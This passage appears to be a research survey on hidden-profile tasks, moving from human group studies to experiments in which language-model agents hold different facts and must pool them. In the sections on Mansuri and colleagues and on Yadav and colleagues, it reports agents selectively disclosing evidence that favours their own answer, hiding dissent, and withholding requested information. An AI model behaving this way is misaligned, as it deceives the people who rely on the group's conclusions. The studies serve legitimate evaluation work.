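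Suppose that learning about a student's poor attendance lowers a person's estimate of the student's grade by 12 points, and that a group of three settles on the average of its members' first estimates. The group's estimate falls by 12 points if all three members know about the attendance, but by only 4 if one does. This happens even if nobody mentions attendance, because the members who know about it lowered their estimates before the discussion began.

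In biased sampling, a private fact loses influence because nobody mentions it. In the common knowledge effect, it has little influence because it shaped only one person's opinion, and its influence may stay weak even after that person reads it aloud. Making everyone list their facts would therefore correct biased sampling, but it would correct the common knowledge effect only if members then changed their estimates. The common knowledge effect resembles the overcounting that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe in majority votes.

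Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Gigone and Hastie's work as evidence that groups often bargain over their members' first preferences instead of discussing the evidence openly. In one of their own groups, all three members named the same candidate and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts.

People may not use evidence properly even when they see all of it. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested people individually instead of in groups. In one experiment, each participant read partial information about job candidates and then the record of a discussion that included every fact. Participants hardly ever solved hidden profiles, even though they had all the information and no one to persuade. The researchers attribute this to people judging new facts in a way that favours their existing preference.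 If they are right, getting every fact into the discussion is necessary but far from sufficient for solving a hidden profile.

### When disagreement helps

Early agreement may be part of the problem, and Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help. In another version of their experiment, they gave two members facts that favoured B and two members facts that favoured C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% when everyone's facts favoured B. But the students' preferences often didn't follow the facts as planned. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a later calculation that at most 15 of the 57 groups started with the intended pattern of preferences.

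In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) asked groups of three to pick one of three candidates for a professorship. None of the groups that began in agreement found the best candidate. Groups split two to one found the best candidate 5% of the time, and groups in which every member preferred a different candidate did so 50% of the time. With three members and three candidates, however, a group that disagrees completely must include someone who already prefers the best one, so the advantage could have come from that person rather than from the disagreement.

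Schulz-Hardt and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding a fourth candidate. Of the four pilots, C had seven positive and three negative attributes, and the others each had four positive and six negative. The facts each member read made C look worst. In a pretest, 87% of students with all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of those with one member's share. The researchers asked participants for their preferences first, then formed groups with the mix of preferences they wanted.

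| Preferences before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All for the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Divided, all for wrong candidates | 46 | 26% |
| Divided, one member for the right candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Full information for everyone | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, with 12 of 46 such groups succeeding, compared with 2 of 28 that started in agreement. The evidence for this is fairly thin, since the difference only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. The benefit of having one member who preferred C is much clearer. These members had no more facts than the others but weighed theirs differently, and their groups discovered C's strengths by talking more about C. Still, 38% of those groups chose someone else.

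It made no difference to the decision whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. In both cases, disagreement mainly made people talk more. Groups that disagreed discussed the candidates for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed took 15 minutes and brought up 54%. Both kinds of group mentioned a larger proportion of the shared facts than of the private ones, and disagreement barely narrowed that gap. It had a clearer effect on repetition, as groups that disagreed repeated facts about twice as often but favoured shared facts and points supporting their first choices less strongly when doing so.

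### Which causes could apply to language models

Repetition is probably one reason human groups fail at hidden-profile tasks. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the failure to people not discounting arguments they have already heard. Agents reading a debate transcript also need to discount repeated arguments. If three agents quote the same press release, an agent that misses the duplication will give it too much weight. Software can remove duplicates more easily than a human committee can, provided the agents name their sources.

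Early preferences could also matter, because many debate procedures make each agent state an answer before it reads the others' reasons, and that answer stays in its context. The closest human parallel is Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants, who formed a view from partial information and then read a written record on their own. Copies of one model that have read mostly the same documents will also tend to start with the same answer. Human groups did worst when all their members initially favored the same wrong answer.

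The effect of status is less likely to carry over to AI agents in its human form. The National Communication Association, an American scholarly society, describes research on *mutual enhancement*, in which people who mention shared facts seem more competent to the rest of the group. Others can confirm a shared fact but must take a private one on trust, so they respond to it less warmly and the speaker may not bring it up again. A language model has no career to protect, though it may have learned from human text to defer to an agent with a title such as "lead" or "expert". Confirmation remains a problem whatever the agents' motives, because an agent without a login to the regulator's register can't check what another agent says it found there.

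Memory limits probably matter much less for agents, at least on short tasks. Stasser and Titus took the fact sheets away before the discussion, as did Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. An agent can keep its documents in context and list every fact in them, which would bring *p* close to 1 and almost close the gap between shared and private facts. The gap could return on tasks too long for the context window.

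The sampling formula also assumes that people choose independently what to mention, which copies of one model may not do. In the extreme case, all four copies would mention the same shared facts and omit the same others. A shared fact would then come up 30% of the time, no more often than a private one, even though all four copies know it.

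## Experiments that split the facts among language-model agents

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, to test whether groups of language-model agents fail the way human groups do. The agents receive their facts in the prompt rather than searching for them, so the researchers know exactly which facts each agent has.

### The evacuation task

In one task, four agents play community leaders who must choose where to evacuate their village. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one fact that the others don't.

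| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | Reached by a bridge; hotels are ready with supplies | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water |
| East Town | Reached by a tunnel; offers shelter and volunteers | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck |
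| North Hill | Reached by a driveway and walking trails; the school is usable but lacks privacy; a mudslide blocks the trails | Nothing |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice, but the private facts show that it is the only one left. The dam will push the river over the bridge, and the fire has cut off the tunnel, but the driveway to North Hill is still open. These private facts are complementary in Dietrich and Spiekermann's sense. An agent that knows only that a truck was heading to the tunnel has no reason to avoid the tunnel or to think the fact worth mentioning.

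Each agent votes alone, joins a discussion and then votes again. The agents speak in turn and can read the earlier messages. Li and colleagues ask the agents for messages of one or two sentences and don't tell them that the others hold different facts. Accuracy is normally the share of agents that vote for the right option, so a group in which one of four agents is right scores 25%.

### Building and checking the tasks

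Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks by hand, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 write the other 57. They told it to write tasks in which the shared facts plus any one private fact point to a wrong option, all the facts together leave only the right one, and every private fact is necessary.

GPT-4.1 produced 200 candidate tasks. The researchers ran each task ten times with GPT-4.1 agents that had all the facts and ten times with agents that each had only some of them, without any discussion. They kept a task if accuracy was at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% when the facts were divided.

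They also gave the three handwritten tasks to 24 groups of four people, who discussed them in a 15-minute online chat. Each person earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group was correct.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

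GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a complete set of facts but worse at assembling one. Discussion closed 54% of the gap to full-information performance for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. This comparison is rough because there were only 24 human groups, spread over three tasks and two conditions.

### Results for 15 models

Li and colleagues then ran all 65 tasks ten times on each of 15 models. Groups with divided facts averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Before discussion, no model scored above 21.7% with divided facts, so discussion usually helped, but most of the gap remained.

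Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, rising from 21.7% to 67.1% against a benchmark of 98.1%. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 55.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 39.4%. GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ended 75 points below its benchmark, the largest gap of any model, and the GPT-5 versions did not clearly beat the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. A model's score when working alone with all the facts is therefore a poor predictor of how well a group of its copies will do.

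The transcripts suggest that agents in the better groups remarked when a fact was new to them, asked for missing facts and gave reasons for disagreeing. Agents in the weaker groups reached a premature consensus, endorsing East Town or another wrong option before anyone had mentioned the private facts.

Part of Gemini-2.5-Pro's lead may come from how often its agents vote correctly before discussion. At a rate of 21.7%, a group of four contains nearly one such agent on average. In the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, human groups with one member who already preferred the right candidate succeeded far more often than groups without one.

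### Longer discussions, larger groups and different instructions

Li and colleagues varied the conditions to see what would help, mostly using GPT-4.1 on the three handwritten tasks. Accuracy was 10.8% after 5 rounds of discussion, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. They suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the error ranges for 15 and 20 rounds just overlap, so the drop at the end may be chance. Accuracy stayed far below 73.3% at every discussion length tested.

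Larger groups generally gained less.

| Agents | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% | 34.8 |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% | 25.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% | 6.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% | 19.7 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.6 |

The decline is uneven, and each group size has its own tasks, so some of the differences may come from the tasks. We would also expect larger groups to do worse because every private fact is necessary and they have more of them. If each agent independently states its fact with a probability of 80%, the group shares all the facts 51% of the time with three agents and 21% with seven. The seven-agent groups did much worse than that, so the extra facts probably aren't the whole explanation.

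Changing the instructions had a moderate effect. Asking the agents to be cooperative or to reason step by step left accuracy between 20% and 25%. Telling them that their information might differ raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, which closed only about half of the gap between 23.3% and the benchmark. With a "very conflictual" instruction, 25.8% of agents voted correctly, but no group had a correct majority because the agents never agreed on an answer.

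### Adding dissenters

Li and colleagues also instructed some of the four agents to take an adversarial, dissenting stance, and tried this with five models.

| Model | No dissenters | Best result | All four dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% (one dissenter) | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 58.3% (four) | 58.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 36.1% (two or three) | 25.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9% | 88.9% (none) | 27.8% |
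| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 77.8% (three) | 50.0% |

Adding one dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. The dissenter's own vote explains at most 25 percentage points of that drop, so it must also have led other agents to vote wrongly. Li and colleagues suggest that dissent helps a group that would otherwise agree too early but disrupts one that already shares facts well.

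In the human experiments on disagreement, participants disagreed because they preferred different candidates, and a member who prefers the right candidate can explain why. But an agent told to object may have no evidence for its objection. A designer who wants to add a dissenter would have to test the effect on the model in question.

### Failing to share or failing to use

A group can miss the right answer because nobody states the decisive facts or because the agents misuse them once stated. Li and colleagues tried to separate these two causes on 18 of the tasks. In one condition, each agent's first message automatically included all the information it had. In another, after each round, an extra agent summarised what the others had disclosed.

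They also tested a two-stage exchange protocol. In the first stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. In the second, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. The agents still don't learn that their facts differ.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
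|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | not tested |
| Exchange protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | not tested |

Forcing agents to disclose their facts almost eliminated the failure, so both models could combine the facts once every agent had them. Li and colleagues conclude that groups fail mainly because agents don't state the facts they hold. For GPT-4.1, the secretary's small effect supports this, since a secretary can't summarize facts that no agent has stated.

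The conclusion fits Gemini-2.5-Flash less well. A secretary that could only repeat disclosed facts raised its accuracy from 17.3% to 71.3%. Either its agents had been stating many of the decisive facts and then overlooking them, which would account for a good share of the failure, or the summaries prompted them to add the missing facts.

The exchange protocol probably works in part because it gives agents enough chances to state every fact. Four agents that each share two facts per round for two rounds can make 16 statements, enough to cover the evacuation task's 11 facts if they avoid repetition. The protocol also makes every agent question the leading option, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed.

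The gains may also be smaller on other tasks. In ordinary discussion, GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% on these 18 tasks but 32.1% on all 58 four-agent tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17.3% and 55.0%. Either these 18 tasks were unusually hard or the runs differed in some other way.

### How much depends on the design

Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write most of the tasks and to select them. Its high benchmark and its poor results before discussion, when the facts were divided, are therefore partly due to the selection. The selection did not depend on results after discussion, so it did not directly favor tasks on which groups fail. All 15 models also fell well short of their own benchmarks, so the failure is not confined to GPT-4.1. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because a task that misleads GPT-4.1 may be easier or harder for a model from another family.

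Because the shared facts in a hidden profile are misleading, nearly every agent starts out wrong, and usually in the same way, as in the human groups that did worst. The 30.1% figure comes from difficult cases, so it doesn't estimate how often agent teams fail in ordinary work. When the shared evidence supports the right answer, a group that ignores its private evidence still gets the answer right. The forecasting experiment by Li, Tao and colleagues is closer to ordinary research because it divides real documents among agents.

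The most serious objection is that agents in HiddenBench, unlike Stasser and Titus's students, get no warning that others may have different facts, and they have to be brief. An agent that assumes everyone has read the same list has no reason to repeat it, and can sensibly use its two sentences to discuss which option is best. Li and colleagues describe the failure as an inability to recognise or act on differences in information, but it could equally be a reasonable response to a misleading situation. Their test with GPT-4.1 partly supports both readings, because telling the agents about the difference helped but left them at half the benchmark.

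In a deployed system, agents would often be told that others have different information. A lead agent that divides a question among its subagents, for example, can tell them that each has read different pages. Some other tests already include this warning. The instructions for the hidden-profile task in *CollabSim* (2026) state that other participants may have information the agent lacks.

### The same tasks with newer models

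The problem persists in newer models when the discussion stays simple. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1% on HiddenBench in a round-robin baseline, compared with 95.4% with full information.

Results are better when the agents know more about their situation. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, ran the 65 tasks in August and September 2026 on nine models, including gpt-5.6-luna and gemini-3.8-flash. They told every agent that each participant held one private piece of information. In each of three rounds, each agent gave an answer and could share its private fact with the group by naming the fact's label. Discussion produced large gains.

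Several things changed at once, so this is not a strict replication. An agent no longer had to work out that the others knew different things, identify which of its facts was private or fit that fact into a short message. The result still fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents can use the facts once they are shared. None of the nine models was among the strongest of late 2026, so it is still unknown how the strongest models would do in the original set-up.

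### Sharing only what supports one's own answer

Mansuri and colleagues also built a hidden-profile task in which five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates. Each fact is a positive finding about one candidate, all findings count equally, and the candidate with more findings is the better one. The shared briefing has three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary panel member also holds one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, which makes four for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. Five such members together have 11 findings for the stronger candidate and 8 for the weaker.

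In some groups, up to three members had enough private findings to work out the right answer on their own. This let the researchers control how many agents started out correct.

Models that reason before answering tended to disclose findings that supported their current choice and withhold those that pointed to the right one. Ding and Pivato assume this behaviour in their model of deliberation. The older GPT-4o-mini more often disclosed enough evidence to settle the question, but when it did, it was less likely to answer correctly. The two faults that Li and colleagues tried to separate therefore occur in different proportions in different models.

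Mansuri and colleagues turned reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, in six models, and all six gained more from discussion. They attribute this to agents privately keeping their own answers instead of adopting the majority's.

They explain their results with a model of how answers spread. An agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*, the withholding rate. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. Agents that state their own view may reconsider when they see disagreement, and γ is the rate at which reconsidering leads them to the right answer, minus the rate at which it leads them away. Starting from a group that is almost entirely wrong, the few correct agents become more numerous only if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* must be below

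*c*\* = γ/(γ + *a*).

If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. A group stays wrong if its agents hide their disagreement more often than that.

On HiddenBench, groups further above their threshold did gain less from discussion. Some groups that started out wrong recovered when agents shared their private facts, but the model predicted too few of these recoveries because it tracks only answers, not facts.

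A follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced each agent's public answer with its private one, so that no agent could hide its disagreement. This improved the result only for GPT-4o-mini. The three newer models in the experiment, gpt-5.6-luna, gemini-3.8-flash and ling-3.0-flash, had already been stating their private answers publicly, so honest answers were not enough to improve their results.

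### When everyone knows who holds what

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) remove the uncertainty about who knows what. Ten agents start with different pieces of information, 100 in total, and a public directory lists who holds each piece. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. It can ask the holders for them, answer requests from others and submit finished tasks. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the researchers instruct all the agents to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asks, always answers and submits at once completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

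The researchers tested eight models. They then ran versions in which software either made all the requests, so the agents only had to answer and submit, or answered them all, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a share of the number the simple program completed.

| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
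| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini withhold information although they gain nothing by it. The evidence is fairly strong for o3, which did well only when software answered requests on its behalf, but weaker for o3-mini. Without automation, o3-mini agents answered 94.6% of the requests they received. Automating the requests should have helped, but it cut their output by two thirds. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed the agents or changed their behaviour in some other way.

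This experiment tests whether agents share information, not what they conclude as a group, because they never give a joint answer. It does show that, with some models, an agent may not send a fact even when it has received a request for it and knows that a colleague lacks it.

### When the facts need computing

The private facts in HiddenBench are easy to combine once someone states them. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested harder combinations by splitting the data for 30 algorithmic tasks among 2 to 100 agents. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, every agent may need data from every other agent. No shared facts mislead the agents, and each can see that it has only part of the data.

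On average, 36.9% of agents submitted the correct answer with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. The researchers also gave a single agent all the data. On the hardest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with the data meant for two agents was right 80% of the time, compared with 41% for a pair of agents. With the data meant for fifty agents, the single agent's rate fell to 26.7% and the group's fell to zero.

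Unlike Li and colleagues, Liu and colleagues argue that the agents exchange enough information but can't work out the answer from it. They cite partly correct answers as evidence. On the easiest tasks, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% for partial correctness but only 62.0% for exact answers.

A nearly correct answer doesn't prove that an agent had all the data, though, and the paper's classification of failures is more mixed. Even on tasks where the computation is hard, the most common failure was stopping too early. In 37.2% of the classified runs, agents submitted before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a group of 100 answered after contacting only 28. Agents that had received all the data made errors in 28.6% of runs, and agents submitted conflicting answers in 29.9%. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

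## How evidence held by few agents is lost in discussion

A final score shows that a group missed the right answer, but not whether any agent mentioned the decisive fact or when that fact dropped out of the discussion. Researchers study the agents' messages to find out. There is usually too much text to read by hand, so they have another language model label it, and the results depend a good deal on what information that model is given.

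### Following single facts through a discussion

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DelibTrace, a method that tracks individual facts across rounds of discussion. GPT-5 splits the background to a disputed question into short, checkable facts and marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change someone's answer. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and the agents exchange messages for three rounds. After each round, a language model records the facts in each message and the side the message takes.

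The experiment covered 710 moral disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,044 public issues from news articles. For the news issues, the table shows the share of critical facts that appeared in at least one agent's latest message, in groups where every agent could read every other agent's messages.

| Model | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
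|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 99.9% | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 99.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

On the moral disputes, GPT-4.1 groups ended with 46.5% of the critical facts, while groups of the other two models ended with 77% and 78%. Most of GPT-4.1's loss seems to come from reading other agents' messages. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents dropped 67.8% of the critical facts in discussion, but 19.2% when they wrote for three rounds without seeing each other's text.

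The agents' positions converged over the same rounds. Wan and colleagues measure this convergence with entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of agents on each side. Entropy is highest for an even split and zero when everyone agrees. In the GPT-4.1 groups, it fell steadily while the agents cited fewer of the facts they had started with.

In this study, a fact is "lost" in any round where no agent mentions it. It may still be in an earlier message, and an agent may have left it out because everyone had already read it. The harm therefore depends on how much of the discussion the judge reads. A judge that reads only the closing messages of a GPT-4.1 group would miss two thirds of the critical facts on a news issue, but one that reads the whole transcript would miss far fewer.

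The paper's scores for individual agents need to be read with more caution. For GPT-4.1 on the news issues, the average agent's score falls from 93.5% to 26.7% in a single round. The score is the number of facts an agent started with and repeated, divided by the number it started with or mentioned. An agent that starts with four facts, repeats all four and adds four it learned from others therefore scores 50%, even though it has lost none of its original facts.

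Specific details were somewhat more likely to disappear than general statements. GPT-5 also judged whether the facts still in circulation would mislead a reader about the issue. On the news issues, it rated them as misleading in 33.9% of cases after the first round and 58.4% after the third.

To see whether this affects answers, Wan and colleagues took clear-cut moral cases that a single agent had judged correctly with the full background. Groups got 19.2% of them wrong. The groups could not do better than the single agent, because the researchers had excluded every case it got wrong. The comparison also doesn't show that missing facts caused the errors.

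Groups can repeat a false claim even when they lose true facts in discussion. In another test on the news issues, one GPT-4.1 agent received misinformation as its evidence and argued the opposite side from the others. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these claims as false when it had the whole article, so the groups fell well short of their full-information benchmark.

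Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but barely changed how many facts they retained. On the news issues, groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with an average of 56% for groups that used only one of these models. The researchers take the mixed groups' result as a sign that diversity slows the loss, but the difference is small.

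### What happens when agents first read each other

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, Virginia Tech, 2026) studies 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. They come from 7,300 runs on eight sets of medical, financial, ethical, coding and other questions. Most groups had three, five or seven agents, running on open models from LLaMA-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. In most tasks, agents answered alone in round 1, then read each other's answers, explanations and confidence scores for up to four more rounds.

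GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed debate and proposed three to eight labels for what had gone wrong, with supporting evidence from the transcript. The researchers merged similar labels, sorted them under six headings and added new ones where the existing ones didn't fit. One debate can carry several labels. The most common was persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep a flawed reading of the question after a correction has appeared. It applied to 62.1% of the failures, and premature consensus applied to 59.6%.

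The number of errors peaked in round 2. Errors in round 1 were more often one agent's own faulty reasoning, whereas in round 2 the agents began to agree on wrong answers. In later rounds, they made fewer new errors but more often failed to correct old ones. The procedure partly explains this pattern, because agents can't follow each other before they have read each other, and every debate had a second round but not all had a third. DelibTrace partly supports the early peak. On the news issues, where every agent could read every other, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 groups dropped more critical facts in the first exchange than in either later one, but Qwen 3.5 groups did not. On the moral disputes, only GPT-4.1 groups did so.

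After agreeing too early, agents ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of cases, 2.79 times the rate in comparable debates at the same stage. But ignored results also tended to come before premature consensus, and Pitre and colleagues don't claim that either causes the other.

People largely agreed with the model's automatic labels. Three annotators read each of 200 failed debates, and the labels scored 0.84 against their combined judgement, on a scale where 1 means no missing or extra labels. This agreement doesn't show that the behaviour the labels describe made the debates fail.

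To test that, the researchers also labelled 500 successful debates. They found premature consensus in 20% of these and in 71% of comparable failures. However, the model was told the outcome when it labelled the failures but not when it labelled the successes.

A fairer comparison in the same paper used 152 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect debate. The model gpt-6-luna labelled all 304 debates without knowing which were correct. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. The definition was slightly stricter, so the two results aren't fully comparable. Even so, much of the gap between 20% and 71% probably comes from the labeller's knowledge of the outcome or from differences between the questions. Groups that agree early are often right, and early agreement does harm only when an agent still holds evidence against it.

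### Correct minorities and missing documents

The researchers can count how often a correct minority loses by comparing each agent's first answer with the answer key, so they don't need a labelling model. Pitre and colleagues found that a correct minority answer lost in 13.5% of all debates and won in 5.8%. On the ethical questions, it lost about fifteen times as often as it won.

Correct minorities won less often in larger groups. Of the debates they either won or lost, they won 41% with three agents, 22% with five and 12% with seven. One reason may be that a lone agent faces two opponents in a group of three but six in a group of seven.

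These agents mostly had the same material, so a correct minority had usually reasoned or guessed better rather than seen evidence the others lacked. But a group that follows the majority would also overrule the only agent that has read the inspection report.

Giving agents documents helped much more than adding agents. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Comparing groups on the same questions gave a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 44 percentage points for the reduction. Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce the failure rate. With seven agents, reasoning errors were rarer, but groups overruled correct minorities more often.

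In this comparison, either every agent on a team had retrieval or none did, so it doesn't show what happens when only one agent has it. The benefit also depends on the questions. On a set of medical questions, teams with textbook retrieval and assigned roles were right 64% of the time, about the same as teams with neither.

### Do agents hide their disagreement?

An agent might withhold its evidence to avoid contradicting the others. To measure this, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent in every round for a public answer and, in a separate request, a private one. An agent counts as withholding dissent if it publicly gives the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the previous round.

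Agents withheld less when told to state their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else. They withheld more, and their groups failed more often, when told that the team valued agreement and that contradicting it was costly. In another test, discussion brought almost no improvement when software replaced every agent's public answer with the majority's.

Agents also withheld private facts less often when those facts were stronger. They withheld least often on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out one option, and more often on the hiring task, where a private finding changes the count by only one. They withheld most often on MedEInst, a set of medical diagnoses where most private findings are neutral and even the crucial one is weak compared with the shared case description.

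"Withholding" is too strong a word for this measure, which compares against the private answer from the previous round and so also counts agents that honestly changed their minds after reading new evidence. Most cases in models that reason before answering looked like such changes of mind, since the visible evidence and the agent's new private answer both favoured the majority. Public and private answers diverged mainly in GPT-4o-mini and under the instruction that valued agreement. Mansuri and colleagues also caution that a private answer is only a reply to a different prompt and may not reveal what the model believes.

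For the newer models, agents hiding their disagreement is probably a smaller problem than agents sharing findings selectively, as they did on the hiring panel. An agent may be reasoning well from a one-sided sample when it joins a wrong majority after seeing mostly findings that support the wrong answer.

### How a slight bias becomes a consensus

Groups can also reach agreement without any evidence. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a model that physicists first developed for magnets. Let *m* be the group's average position, from −1 if all agents choose one option to +1 if all choose the other. In simplified form, the position in the next round is

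*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(*k* *m*(*t*) + *b*)/*T*].

Here *k* is the strength of conformity multiplied by the number of agents each agent hears, and *b* is a bias that all the agents share. *T* is noise, for which Okawa uses the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's output is. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. When *x* is small, tanh(*x*) is close to *x*, so without bias each round multiplies a small *m* by about *k*/*T*. A slight lean therefore grows if *k*/*T* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

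For example, suppose *b*/*T* is 0.1, so agents pick the favoured option 55% of the time before reading each other. If *k*/*T* is 2, the share rises to 65%, 80%, 93% and 97% over the next four rounds. If *k*/*T* is 0.5, the share settles at about 60%.

Okawa tested the model with agents that saw only each other's choices. The agents either picked between two neutral symbols or decided which set of tasks to give Jane and which to give John. At low temperatures, even weak biases grew into near-unanimous choices, but higher temperatures suppressed this effect. In a more realistic test, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents assembling stock portfolios converged on American shares at low temperatures. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek agents weakened the biased consensus on the simple tasks.

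The model doesn't fit all the results. Okawa's estimates of conformity from the Jane and John debates were negative for the GPT models, which would mean that they moved away from each other's choices. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano groups amplified small biases on the same task.

No agent in the controlled tests held private evidence, so the tests show how a group can agree without evidence but not how it overrides evidence that a member has. In a hidden profile, the misleading shared facts or a tendency from training could act as the bias. In DelibTrace, the agents began with assigned positions, but in 59% to 76% of cases the final majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. Chance alone would produce a match about half the time on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, so this suggests that the model's own tendency influenced the outcome moderately.

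### Who hears whom

In Okawa's model, agents that hear more colleagues conform more. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied this directly. Groups of seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. Each agent gave an answer *y* (0 for true, 1 for false) and a confidence *p*, and a formula combined these with the answers of the agents it could hear:

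*s* = [*α* *p* *y* + (1 − *α*) Σ *p*<sub>j</sub>*y*<sub>j</sub>] / [*α* *p* + (1 − *α*) Σ *p*<sub>j</sub>].

The sums run over the agent's neighbours, and *α* is the weight it gives to itself. Its updated answer is "false" if *s* is at least 0.5.

Under the formula, an agent that alone has the right answer may give it up if it hears from too many others. Suppose all agents are equally confident and *α* is 0.75, so the agent's own answer has a weight of 0.75 and each neighbour's has 0.25. In a ring, the agent hears from two others with a combined weight of 0.50, so it keeps its answer. If it hears from all six, their combined weight is 1.50 and it switches in the first round. The quality of its evidence affects the outcome only through the confidence scores.

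In the experiments, groups in denser networks agreed faster and were, on average, somewhat more accurate. With *α* at 0.75, GPT-4o groups in a ring were right 79% of the time and took 5.1 rounds to agree, compared with 85% and 3.4 rounds when every agent heard from all the others. The researchers report only that standard errors stayed below 9 points, so the gain in accuracy may be due to chance. Groups in denser networks also gave more wrong answers with high confidence, especially when agents gave their own views little weight.

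Han and colleagues also tested groups in which a central agent makes the decision. When the central agent ran on GPT-3.5, it agreed with 81% of the GPT-3.5 agents reporting to it but only 69% of the GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were right more often. Familiar reasoning may have influenced it more. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so some of this agreement would occur even if the reporting agents had no influence on the central agent.

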